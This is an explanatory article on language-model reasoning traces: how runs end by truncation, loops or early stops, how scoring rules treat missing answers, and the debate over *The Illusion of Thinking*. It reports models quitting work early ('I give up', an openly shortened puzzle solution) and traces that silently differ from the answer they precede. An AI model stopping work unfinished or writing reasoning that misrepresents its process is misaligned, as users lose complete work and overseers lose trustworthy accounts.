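# Early stopping, missing final answers and self-correction in the reasoning traces of language models

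## What a reasoning trace is and the ways it can end

A reasoning trace is the working text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Models trained to write one are called reasoning models, and they may write pages of calculations, checks and abandoned attempts before a one-line reply. Researchers and developers read these traces to see how a model reached its answer. This is harder when the reasoning stops before the work is done, when the run ends without an answer, or when the model reaches an answer and then changes it. Each case matters for judging how accurate a model's first answer is and how far a reader can trust the written reasoning.

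### Tokens, trace and response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole text of T tokens after a question q is therefore a product of single steps:

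$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid q,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In ordinary generation, the model cannot delete what it has written. If it writes a wrong number, the number stays in the text that all later steps depend on, and the model can only correct it by writing more. This is why corrections appear in traces. The vocabulary also contains special tokens that mark an end, and the model stops when the software picks one of them, just as it picks any other token.

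A model that answers directly has to be right on the first attempt, which is the reason Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives for having a trace. With a trace, the model can restate the problem, try an approach, check an intermediate result and drop a path that fails. The response draws on this work because the trace is part of the text that each response token depends on.

A marker has to separate the reasoning trace from the response. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, the documentation of a program for running models, describes two common formats. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, puts the trace between an opening and a closing "think" tag, and the answer follows directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write messages to named channels, with the trace in one called "analysis" and the answer in one called "final". The end-of-thinking token is the marker that closes the trace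 and opens the response, though gpt-oss uses a short sequence of markers for this. The response is the text after the marker, and the final answer is the answer given there, which graders score.

The model writes the end-of-thinking token the same way it writes any other token. At every point in the trace, this token has some probability of coming next, usually a tiny one, and the reasoning ends when the model writes it. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also insert the token by hand, and the model will continue as if it had written the token itself.

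Trace and response usually share one token budget, the maximum number of tokens that a run may generate. With budget B, the run has to satisfy

$$n_{\text{trace}}+n_{\text{response}}\le B$$

and since the trace comes first, the response gets what is left over. In a usage record printed in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens went to reasoning, which leaves at most 162 for the reply. Under a budget of 1,000 the same run would have ended inside its trace. A more recent version of the guide from OpenAI puts the usual length of the reasoning anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 for reasoning and output when a developer starts out.

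Developers can also ask for more or less reasoning without setting a hard limit. Anthropic describes its "effort" setting as soft guidance and the token maximum as strict. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a "thinking budget" for Gemini 2.5 models, which the model may overshoot or undershoot. A short trace under a low effort setting is therefore not evidence that the run was cut short.

One trace followed by one response is a simplification for many current systems. OpenAI describes models that produce visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and that reason again between calls to tools such as a search engine. The simplification is adequate for a single mathematics question.

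### How training made traces long

Long traces came out of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model generates attempts, a procedure scores them, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its forerunner DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human-written examples of reasoning. Simple rules scored its attempts. One checked whether the answer was correct, by matching it against a known solution or running the code, and another checked whether the model had used the required format.

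The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares attempts at the same question with each other. If the model makes G attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, attempt i receives the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If three of eight attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right attempt then scores about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes every token of a right attempt more likely and every token of a wrong attempt less likely, whatever that token contributed. If attempts that contain a "wait" and a second calculation are right more often, the "wait" becomes more likely along with their other tokens.

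Under this reward's correctness rule, an attempt that makes a mistake, corrects it and ends on the right answer earns as much as one that was right from the start. The rule also doesn't check whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists extended reasoning and self-reflection among the behaviours that reinforcement learning brings out. Outputs first get shorter while the model learns basic skills, then lengthen as it learns to link those skills into plans. Some of the work reviewed finds internal patterns for backtracking (going back to an earlier step to try another path) in models before reinforcement learning, so this training may mostly teach a model when to use them.

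R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. For R1 itself, according to the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of a conversational, human-sounding thinking process. It then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on selected outputs (roughly 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*) and ran a second round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. When an R1 trace sounds like a person thinking aloud, the tone is at least partly a result of this training, so it is weak evidence about the model's underlying computation.

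### Raw traces and summaries

How much of the trace a user can see depends on the company. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model can read every token of its trace. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows that its paid service also returns the trace, in a field separate from the answer.

Developers who run OpenAI's gpt-oss can read the raw trace. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells them not to show it to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's own instructions. But OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of the models it hosts itself. Developers can request a summary, and they pay for the hidden tokens whether or not they request one.

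Google likewise returns summaries of what it calls the model's raw thoughts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). On many newer models, Anthropic omits even the summary unless the developer asks for it, and no setting returns the raw text.

A summary of a reasoning trace is poor evidence of whether the model changed its answer. Anthropic has a different model write the summary. The company says that the summary preserves the key ideas, but it may well leave out a slip that the original model fixed two lines later. The summary's length doesn't show how long the trace was either, because its token count differs from the number of tokens that the original model generated and the customer paid for. For these reasons, most research on stopping and self-correction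 uses open-weight models, and outsiders can rarely check the assumption that its results also hold for the leading commercial systems.

### A worked example

Here is an invented trace, far shorter than a real one. The question is "What is 17 × 24?"

> *Trace:* 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68. 340 + 68 = 408.
>
> *Response:* 17 × 24 = 408.

The trace contains two candidate answers, which are complete answers to the question that the model wrote down while reasoning. The first answer is 398. The 340 doesn't count because it is an intermediate result. The correction begins at "Wait" and ends at the second candidate, 408. Nobody told the model that it had made a mistake, so this is self-correction in the strict sense. The final answer is the 408 in the response. A grader who reads only the response marks the run as correct and doesn't see that the first answer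 was wrong.

Small changes to the run produce quite different cases.

Suppose the budget runs out just after "340 + 68 = 408". The trace contains the right number, but the model never wrote the end-of-thinking token or a response. This is a missing answer, and whoever scores the test decides whether to count it as wrong.

Suppose instead that the model writes the end-of-thinking token straight after 398 and responds "398". It has stopped early, with some of its budget unused, and might have caught its error if it had written one more line. This run looks the same as one that finished properly but was wrong.

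The trace can also end at 398, without any "wait", while the response gives 408. This is a silent correction, in which the error disappears between the trace and the response and the text never mentions it. The model generates the response with the trace in view, but it doesn't have to copy the trace's last number. A person who read only the trace would expect the wrong answer, and the trace looks unfaithful, in that it doesn't reflect the process that produced the 408.

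### How runs end

| Ending | What brings it about | In the 17 × 24 run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal completion | The model closes the trace, answers, and writes its end marker | Response "408" |
| Voluntary stop | The model ends its reasoning or its output before the task is finished, with budget left | It closes the trace at 398 |
| Truncation | The token budget runs out | The text breaks off at "340 + 68" |
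| Early exit | An outside procedure closes the trace and makes the model answer | A monitoring program inserts the end-of-thinking token after 398 |
| Endless repetition | The model repeats itself and never writes an end marker | "Wait, let me check" again and again |

Normal completion and voluntary stop look identical, because in both the model writes its own end marker. Telling them apart requires judging whether the task was finished, which is easy for a sum and much harder for a request to find all the bugs in a program. Endless repetition is also hard to separate from truncation, because it nearly always continues until a token limit cuts it off.

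The logs that companies provide record the mechanism that stopped a response, so a single code can cover different kinds of ending. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the codes that can come with a response. One code means that the model ended its turn naturally, and it covers both proper completions and voluntary stops. Another means that the run hit the token limit, which could happen during a long and useful calculation or in a loop. A third means that the context window (the total amount of text a model can take in, including the question) is full, which amounts to truncation by a different limit. Codes for a tool call or a paused turn mean that the work is still going on. A refusal code covers cases where a safety filter stepped in, and OpenAI has a similar label for responses that its content filter interrupted.

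An empty response is the hardest case to interpret. The trace may have used up the budget on real work or on repetition. Anthropic also describes responses of two or three tokens that have no content but carry the code for a natural ending. These typically follow a tool result, and one cause is that the developer adds text right after such results, so the model falls into a pattern of ending its turn there. A filter may also have blocked the output, or the developer's program may have lost the answer, for instance by looking for a closing tag in the output of a model that uses channels.

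A short output or an empty trace can wrongly suggest that a model stopped early. For long tasks with tools, OpenAI advises developers to label each message from some of its models as either commentary or final answer. If the label is missing, a remark such as "I'll inspect the logs" can be mistaken for the final answer, and the model seems to have quit after one sentence. With Anthropic's models, an empty thinking field may only mean that the display setting hides the text, whereas a response with no thinking block can mean that the model skipped the reasoning because the question was simple.

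The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A larger budget lets a run finish if it was near its answer, but only prolongs a loop. When a response is empty but ended naturally, Anthropic advises against resending the same conversation, because the model has already ended its turn and will tend to do so again. It suggests fixing the message structure first and, if that doesn't work, adding a new message that asks the model to continue. With a hosted model, the token count can show that reasoning used the whole budget, but telling a loop from slow progress requires the raw trace.

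## Runs that end without a final answer

A run can end without a usable answer for four reasons. The model may use up its token budget while still reasoning, get stuck repeating itself, or answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. The request may also fail on its way to or from the model. All four tend to look alike in a table of results, as a zero or a blank, although an unrecognised answer may well be correct and a failed request usually has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

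### A budget spent on the trace

When the reasoning trace uses up the token budget it shares with the final answer, no tokens are left for the answer, even if the model was close to reaching one. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the developer then receives a response with the status "incomplete" and a field giving the token limit as the reason. This can happen before any visible text appears, and the developer still pays for the tokens used.

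In an extreme case from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, with thinking switched on and a limit of 256 tokens. Traces averaged 256 tokens and answers averaged zero. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found some correct answers in the unfinished traces.

Nie, Liu and colleagues report the most detailed measurements in *The Coupling Tax* (2026). They ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with thinking on and with it off, under the same limit on total output. At 256 tokens, 98.6% of the runs with thinking hit the limit, and accuracy was 18.0% with thinking and 87.5% without. At 512 tokens, 62.6% of the runs with thinking hit the limit, and accuracy was 56.9% with thinking and 93.1% without. Thinking matched the accuracy of the direct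 mode only at 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average to do what the direct mode did with 153. The "coupling tax" is this loss, which arises because the reasoning and the answer share one token budget.

Under a tight limit, the tax can also reverse the ranking of models. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model that writes longer traces, finished only 0.7% of its GSM8K runs within 512 tokens and scored 18.4%, far below the smaller model's 56.9%. It scored 95.5% with thinking off, so the low score doesn't show that the model was bad at arithmetic. Even at 4,096 tokens, it scored lower with thinking (87.5%) than without (98.0%).

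These figures suggest that 512 tokens is too low a limit for a reasoning model, and OpenAI's advice to reserve at least 25,000 is far above any limit in this experiment. But researchers can run into the problem by accident, even on questions that involve no mathematics. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who invented the radio, the telephone and other things with a disputed inventor. Their general limit was 1,500 output tokens, which seems generous for such questions. With reasoning on by default, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. The team reran both models with reasoning off and raised MiniMax's limit to 3,000 tokens. The shares of complete answers rose to about 95% and 99%, respectively.

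That fixed the data, but the study now describes how GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 answer without reasoning, which is not their default behavior. This may not matter much for a study of which inventor a model names, but the same fix would remove what a study of reasoning is meant to examine.

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) reports similar losses in tests of a system that retrieves passages from a structured collection of concepts and gives them to a language model. In the main comparison, which ran Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 1,536 tokens, 42 of 234 completions used the whole budget on reasoning and produced no output. Control runs at the same limit lost between 36% and 50% of completions, depending on the condition. A later set at 4,096 tokens lost 1.8% to 5.4%. That set also allowed one retry at 8,192 tokens and tested a somewhat different list of conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate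 the effect of the larger budget, though the larger budget probably explains most of the improvement.

| Model | Questions | Token limit | Runs without a finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Nie and colleagues) | GSM8K | 256 | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (Nie and colleagues) | GSM8K | 512 | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Nie and colleagues) | GSM8K | 512 | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (Nie and colleagues) | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 4,096 | 22% |
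| GLM-5.1 (Guey and colleagues) | Disputed inventions | probably 1,500 | about 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (O'Hare) | Main comparison | 1,536 | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (O'Hare) | Control runs | 1,536 | 36–50% |

These rates depend on the model, the question and the limit, so they can't be generalized to all reasoning models. Most of the models tested have open weights. OpenAI's warning about incomplete responses shows that a hosted commercial model can also stop before giving a final answer, but it doesn't give a rate.

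### What truncation does to a score

Nie and colleagues express the effect in a short formula. Let b be the budget, and let F(b) be the share of runs that would finish on their own within b tokens. The remaining share, 1 − F(b), is the truncation rate. Every run either finishes or gets cut off, so the correct runs divide into two groups that don't overlap:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{correct and finished})+P(\text{correct and truncated})$$

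Each term on the right is the share of runs in that group multiplied by the accuracy inside it. Write $\alpha_c$ for the accuracy of finished (complete) runs and $\alpha_t$ for the accuracy of truncated ones. Then

$$\text{Acc}(b)=F(b)\,\alpha_c+(1-F(b))\,\alpha_t$$

This formula is the law of total probability, which the paper doesn't claim as new. It is useful because researchers can measure each part separately. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K at 512 tokens, finished runs were right 99.0% of the time and truncated runs 31.8%. With 37.4% of runs finished, the formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which is the accuracy the team observed. This match is expected because all the numbers come from the same runs. A stronger check used random samples of 50 problems to predict accuracy across several budgets, and the predictions were off by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

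A truncated run can still be scored as correct because the scoring program searched the unfinished text for an answer and took the last number if it found nothing better. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, a trace that stopped right after "408" would count as correct, but one that stopped at "340 + 68" would count as wrong because the program would take 68 as its answer.

The split between the two groups is also approximate. The 37.4% includes only runs that used less than 95% of the budget. The share rises to 41.3% if every run that stopped before the limit counts as finished, so some runs in the truncated group had ended by themselves.

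Someone has to decide what a truncated run is worth, and the decision can matter more than any difference between models. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of runs hit the limit while the two accuracies stay at 99.0% and 31.8%. (In practice they would change with the budget, because longer problems would move into the finished group.)

| Treatment of truncated runs | Score at an assumed 40% truncation | Score at the measured 62.6% |
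|---|---|---|
| Score whatever answer the program finds | 72.1% | 56.9% |
| Count them all as wrong | 59.4% | 37.0% |
| Drop them | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Dropping the truncated runs gives the same score in both columns, because the truncation rate no longer enters the calculation. At 256 tokens, only 1.4% of the runs with thinking finished, and all of them were right, so dropping the rest would give a misleading score of 100% at a setting where the model's accuracy was 18.0%.

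The distortion nearly always favours the model, because the lost runs aren't a random sample. Hard problems tend to need longer traces, which are more likely to hit the token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded by difficulty, Qwen3-8B scored 81.4% on the easiest level and 21.6% on the hardest with thinking on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Part of that gap would exist under any limit, and these scores alone don't show how much of it comes from truncation. But Nie and colleagues also followed 284 MATH-500 problems that the model had failed to finish within 512 tokens with thinking off. With thinking on, it finished 8.8% of them within 2,048 tokens and 44.7% within 4,096. An evaluator who drops truncated runs therefore mostly excludes the problems that took the model the most work, and reports its accuracy on the rest.

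Counting every truncated run as wrong can understate a model's ability. Verma compared limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens for Qwen3-8B on 512 GSM8K problems, apparently with thinking off. The larger limit changed 197 results from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, so the model could solve those 197 problems when it had enough tokens.

The formula puts limits on how far wrong either policy can be. If the finished runs would give the same answers under a larger budget, then the accuracy with unlimited room lies somewhere in the range

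$$F(b)\,\alpha_c\;\le\;\text{Acc}(\infty)\;\le\;F(b)\,\alpha_c+(1-F(b))$$

The lower end of the range is the accuracy if every truncated run would have ended wrong, and the upper end is the accuracy if every one would have ended right. The range is 59.4% to 99.4% for the invented case with 40% truncation, and 37.0% to 99.6% for the real runs at 512 tokens. The real runs are therefore very weak evidence of what the model could do with enough tokens. Narrowing the range requires a lower truncation rate, and no scoring rule can substitute for that.

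How to treat runs without a final answer depends on the question. If a company plans to run the model with a limit of 512 tokens, a missing answer is a failure for its customers and should count as one. If the question is what the model can solve, the truncated runs should be repeated with a higher token limit. It is hard to think of a question for which dropping them gives the right answer. The 99.0% is still useful because it shows that, on these problems, a run that finished well within a tight limit was very probably correct. Nie and colleagues suggest using early finishing as a sign of confidence that requires no extra computation.

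The same formula gives the point at which thinking starts to pay. Setting the accuracy with thinking equal to the accuracy without it, $\text{Acc}_{nt}$, and solving for the share of finished runs gives

$$F(b^*)=\frac{\text{Acc}_{nt}-\alpha_t}{\alpha_c-\alpha_t}$$

With the values for Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, this is (93.1 − 31.8)/(99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. Roughly nine in ten runs would have to finish for thinking to match direct answering, but fewer than four in ten did. The paper gives a threshold of about 97% for the 27-billion-parameter model. These thresholds are high because GSM8K is easy enough that the direct mode rarely fails. The threshold would be lower on problems where the direct mode often fails, but the traces would also be longer.

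### Repairing a data set with missing runs

Researchers seldom apply one policy throughout, and O'Hare used several. In the main comparison, each question went to the same model twice, once with the looked-up passages and once without. The 42 empty completions affected 28 of the 117 question pairs, and O'Hare reran both halves of each affected pair with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Three pairs still had an empty answer in one half, so O'Hare dropped them. The published result therefore combines 89 pairs run with a limit of 1,536 tokens and 25 run with a limit of 4,096, which O'Hare discloses. In a separate test of ten models with a limit of 2,048 tokens, GLM-4.6 hit the limit on 174 answers. O'Hare reran five of those and scored the rest as they stood.

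When one run in a pair ends without a final answer, it is more careful to rerun both with the larger budget, because rerunning only the unanswered one would give its condition an advantage unrelated to the looked-up passages. Dropping whole pairs is less harmful here than dropping single runs, because both conditions lose the same questions. The remaining questions may still be easier than the original set, so a difference between the conditions that appears mainly on hard questions would look too small.

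When Guey and colleagues had several attempts at the same question, they used the cleanest one. This makes sense for removing broken text, but it would need more care in a test of accuracy. Because they generated answers with some randomness, each new attempt is another chance to answer correctly, and a model that often fails to finish would get more chances than one that always finishes.

### Loops

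A run that has begun to repeat itself usually continues until it uses up its budget. It may repeat numbers, such as a string of digits in a division that the model keeps extending, or a statement, such as "Wait, let me check that again" followed by the same check. Numerical loops are easy for a program to detect because the text repeats exactly. In a statement loop, the wording can change while the reasoning repeats, and someone reading a page of it may not be able to tell it from slow progress.

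Repetition tends to sustain itself. Models learn from documents in which a passage that has appeared five times in a row often appears a sixth time, so a few repetitions make another one more likely. Suppose that in each round of a loop the model has a probability ε of writing something else and getting out. The chance that it is still looping after k rounds is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

and the average number of rounds is 1/ε. With ε at 1% and a 20-token sentence, the loop takes up about 2,000 tokens on average, which is more than the whole budget in some of the experiments above. If ε shrinks as the copies pile up, the loop may last until the limit, whatever the limit is.

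Temperature affects ε directly. It is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. The model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature T:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A lower temperature makes the most probable token even more probable. Suppose a model in a loop has two options, and at T = 1 it continues with a probability of 99% and breaks out with a probability of 1%. At T = 0.5, the odds of 99 to 1 become 99² to 1, and the chance of breaking out falls to about 0.01%. At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), the software always takes the most probable token, so the run leaves the loop only if the growing text changes which token that is.

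Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to escape a loop, but it also makes unlikely tokens more likely everywhere else in the trace, including in the middle of a calculation. It doesn't address whatever caused the loop, or help a run that is too long for its token budget. Nie and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results and repeated part of the test at a temperature of 0.7, with 200 problems and a limit of 256 tokens. No run with thinking finished, so greedy decoding doesn't explain the truncation they found at that limit.

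Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, ran five open-weight models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, at ordinary settings (a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 4,096 tokens). Between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's outputs never reached an end-of-thinking token, and the team found that repetition was the main cause. The share was 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, 2.9% for Qwen3-14B and 6.2% for Qwen3-8B. This is only weak evidence that larger models loop less, because the figures cover all unfinished traces and three models from one family can't establish a trend.

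The other two models in the test, each with about eight billion parameters, were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 models, meaning that they were trained to imitate text written by these stronger "teacher" models. They left 6.7% and 6.8% of their traces unfinished, compared with 6.2% for Qwen3-8B. Distillation could plausibly make loops more common, because a model can pick up its teacher's habit of stopping to check without the skill to take the next difficult step, and then repeating the check is the easiest way to go on. But the comparison doesn't include the teachers, and a difference of about half a percentage point is too small to show whether distillation has this effect.

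Comparing how often the teacher and student loop would also leave the cause unclear, because each model writes its own trace and the student may have reached a worse position before the loop began. A restart experiment avoids this problem by taking a trace in which the student got stuck, cutting it shortly before the repetition starts, and having both models continue from the same prefix. If the teacher moves on and the student loops again, the cause lies in how the student continues and not only in the text it had already written. If both get stuck, the prefix is the more likely cause. Each cut needs several continuations, because a single one may escape the loop or get stuck by chance.

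Rerunning the truncated cases with double the token budget is a fairly good way to tell whether a run was looping or just needed more tokens. Runs that were making progress begin to finish, while looping runs mostly hit the new limit too. Where the raw trace is available, reading its last few hundred tokens takes less work.

### Answers that the scoring program misses

After a run ends, a program searches the text for the answer, usually by matching a pattern. A strict program might accept only what follows "The answer is". If the model instead wrote its answer in a LaTeX box (`\boxed{}`), the program finds nothing and records a failure.

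The resulting errors can be very large. Jo and colleagues scored Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with several rules. A strict rule from a widely used testing toolkit, which looked for a few exact phrases, gave 3.3%. A looser rule that the team wrote, which allowed for more phrasings and for mathematical symbols, gave 89.6%. A score of 3.3% on grade-school problems is implausible for a model of this kind, so the error gets noticed, but smaller errors are more dangerous because they are easier to miss. On MMLU, the strict rule ranked Qwen3-8B above both larger Qwen3 models tested, while other rules ranked the three models differently.

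Verma isolated the effect of the extraction rule by generating one set of GSM8K answers with Qwen3-8B and scoring the same text under three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases like "final answer" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. A more permissive rule therefore doesn't always raise the score, even though it misses fewer answers.

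This second kind of mistake can easily happen in a reasoning trace, which may contain several candidate answers. In one example from Jo and colleagues, a rule took its answer from the trace instead of using the one in the response. Such a rule can credit the model with an answer it later rejected, or mark it wrong for an error it had already corrected. In the 17 × 24 example, a program that stopped at the first "17 × 24 =" would read 398.

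The scoring rule also determines how many answers count as missing. Jo and colleagues used the best-performing rule for each model on the MMLU runs that never closed their trace. Rules that look for phrases such as "the answer is B" found no answer in 31% to 55% of these unfinished texts, while rules that take an option letter near the end failed on only 4% and 8%. The comparison is rough because the rules were applied to different models. But a text of a few thousand tokens about options A to D will nearly always contain one of those letters, and a rule that accepts it replaces a missing answer with a guess.

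The GSM8K figures of Nie and colleagues show signs of the same problem. They report that without any help in recovering answers, accuracy at 512 tokens would fall from 56.9% to under 6%, and they attribute this to truncated runs that contain no readable answer. Truncation can't explain the whole drop, because the 37.4% of runs that finished were 99.0% accurate and so contribute 37 percentage points on their own. For the score to fall below 6%, the strict rule must also miss most of the finished runs, presumably because they gave the right number without the expected marker. Part of the apparent effect of truncation under a strict rule is therefore a formatting problem.

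To avoid writing more patterns, Jo and colleagues ask the model again. They give it the question and its earlier output, add "Answer:", and let it reply with thinking turned off. With this method, Qwen3-32B scored 95.0% on GSM8K. On MMLU, the Qwen3 models ranked by size as expected, with 87.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model, 85.0% for the middle one and 83.3% for the smallest. The team also hand-labelled 300 MMLU cases in which the pattern rules and the second request disagreed, and the second request matched the human labels far more often.

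The second request is a reasonable way to read off the answer from a finished run, though the team concedes that the new reply sometimes differs from the answer the model had stated. When a run never finished, the request makes the model commit to an answer it hadn't given, which is forced answering. A score that includes such answers doesn't show how often the model would have answered by itself.

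### Failed requests

A request can also fail for reasons unrelated to the text, such as a service error, a dropped connection, or a fault in the user's program that loses the reply. Guey and colleagues tried a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to help classify the answers they had collected, but dropped it because about 23% of the calls returned service errors. (GLM-5.1's share of complete answers in the same study is the same figure by coincidence.) The error rate describes the service on a particular day, so counting the errors as wrong classifications would be a mistake. The obvious remedy is to send the request again.

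Time-outs differ from other technical faults because they mostly affect requests with long traces. If the user's program stops waiting after a minute, that time limit acts as a token limit. Dropping the timed-out requests as technical faults favours the model, as dropping truncated runs does. An evaluator can check for this by resending the failed requests with a longer time limit and seeing whether their traces are longer than average.

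### What a published score should state

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know at least the token budget, the share of runs that reached it, and the scoring rule, including how runs without an answer were handled. Verma also asks for the distribution of actual output lengths, the conditions under which generation stops, and the treatment of responses with several candidate answers. For reasoning models, he wants separate counts of reasoning and answer tokens, since a total can hide that the answer had no tokens.

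He also recommends choosing the budget by raising it on a separate sample of questions until almost no runs reach the limit and the score stops changing. For the short GSM8K answers in his tests, that happened at about 1,024 tokens. Raising the budget to 4,096 did not improve accuracy, and the average length rose only from 290 to 293 tokens because most runs stopped by themselves. Reasoning traces will need a much larger budget, but an overly large one wastes more tokens when runs loop, since each looping run uses all of it.

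The same token budget can produce very different scores. Verma and Nie et al. both ran Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test set with a limit of 256 tokens, greedy decoding and thinking off (apparently, in Verma's case). Verma got 51.55% and Nie et al. got 87.5%. Truncation explains most of the difference, since 59.2% of Verma's runs hit the limit, compared with only about 11% of the runs by Nie et al. When given enough room, Verma's answers averaged about 290 tokens and Nie et al.'s about 150, perhaps because the prompts differed. At 512 tokens, where few runs in either study hit the limit, the scores were 92.04% and 93.1%.

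## Models that stop before the work is finished

A model can also stop before the task is done, with plenty of budget left. Though easy to distinguish from truncation, these stops are hard to tell from justified short answers, since a short trace is often enough to answer a question.

A short trace isn't evidence of a voluntary stop unless something else shows that the task was unfinished. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest and wrote only 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 wrote 24,015 and solved 32.0%. Trace length also varies with difficulty. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote more tokens for sums with a carry than for sums without one, at every effort setting.

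A voluntary stop also differs from underthinking, in which a model drops a promising approach and starts another. A model that underthinks keeps reasoning, often for much longer than it does in a successful run.

Some voluntary stops are obvious. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on the Sunday Puzzle from the American broadcaster NPR, in which reasoning models often wrote "I give up" partway through and then answered wrongly. In *Process or Result?* (2025), researchers sent DeepSeek-R1 its own earlier reasoning on certain word problems, and it worked through most of the problem again before returning an empty answer. More often, though, the model gives a confident wrong answer after a fairly short trace, and researchers disagree about why the trace was short.

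### The argument of *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known version of this disagreement began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size N they could increase without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^N-1$ moves.
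- Checker Jumping: swap N red and N blue checkers on a line, which takes $(N+1)^2-1$ moves.
- River Crossing: take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The models were DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. The team analysed 25 samples per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The argument goes roughly like this:

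1. The puzzles are a fair test of reasoning, because the rules stay fixed and a simulator decides what is correct.
2. As N grows, the models at first write more thinking tokens.
3. Near the size at which accuracy falls to about zero, the number of thinking tokens starts to fall, although the puzzles are still getting harder.
4. Most of these runs end well below the token limit, so a lack of budget doesn't explain the fall.
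5. The models therefore have a limit on how far their reasoning can scale with difficulty.

The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As further support, the team put the algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, and the same happened with Checker Jumping.

Even if the first four statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. A falling token count shows that the models wrote less. They might have written less because more reasoning would have been useless, or because training gave them a habit of stopping before they reached answers they could have found. Only the first explanation describes a limit on reasoning in the sense the paper's argument requires.

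### Did the models just shorten their answers?

Lawsen (2025) offered another explanation the same month in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. By Lawsen's account, Claude Opus did most of the writing. The comment quotes a model that broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen argues that an automatic checker can't distinguish a model that is unable to solve the puzzle from one that doesn't write out hundreds of moves.

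The quotation shows a real voluntary stop, but it comes from someone else's replication on Twitter, and the comment gives no figure for how often this happens. Shojaee and colleagues also analysed only responses in the requested format, which may have excluded some lists that the model openly shortened.

At first Lawsen also argued that the token limit was too tight, which would have undercut the fourth statement. The corrected version of the comment gives that up. At about 10 tokens per move, the final list for N disks needs

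$$T(N)\approx 10\,(2^N-1)$$

tokens plus some overhead. For 8 disks, around where the models began to fail, this is about 2,550 tokens. For 12 disks it is about 41,000, which still fits within 64,000 if the trace is short. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests instead that the models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon.

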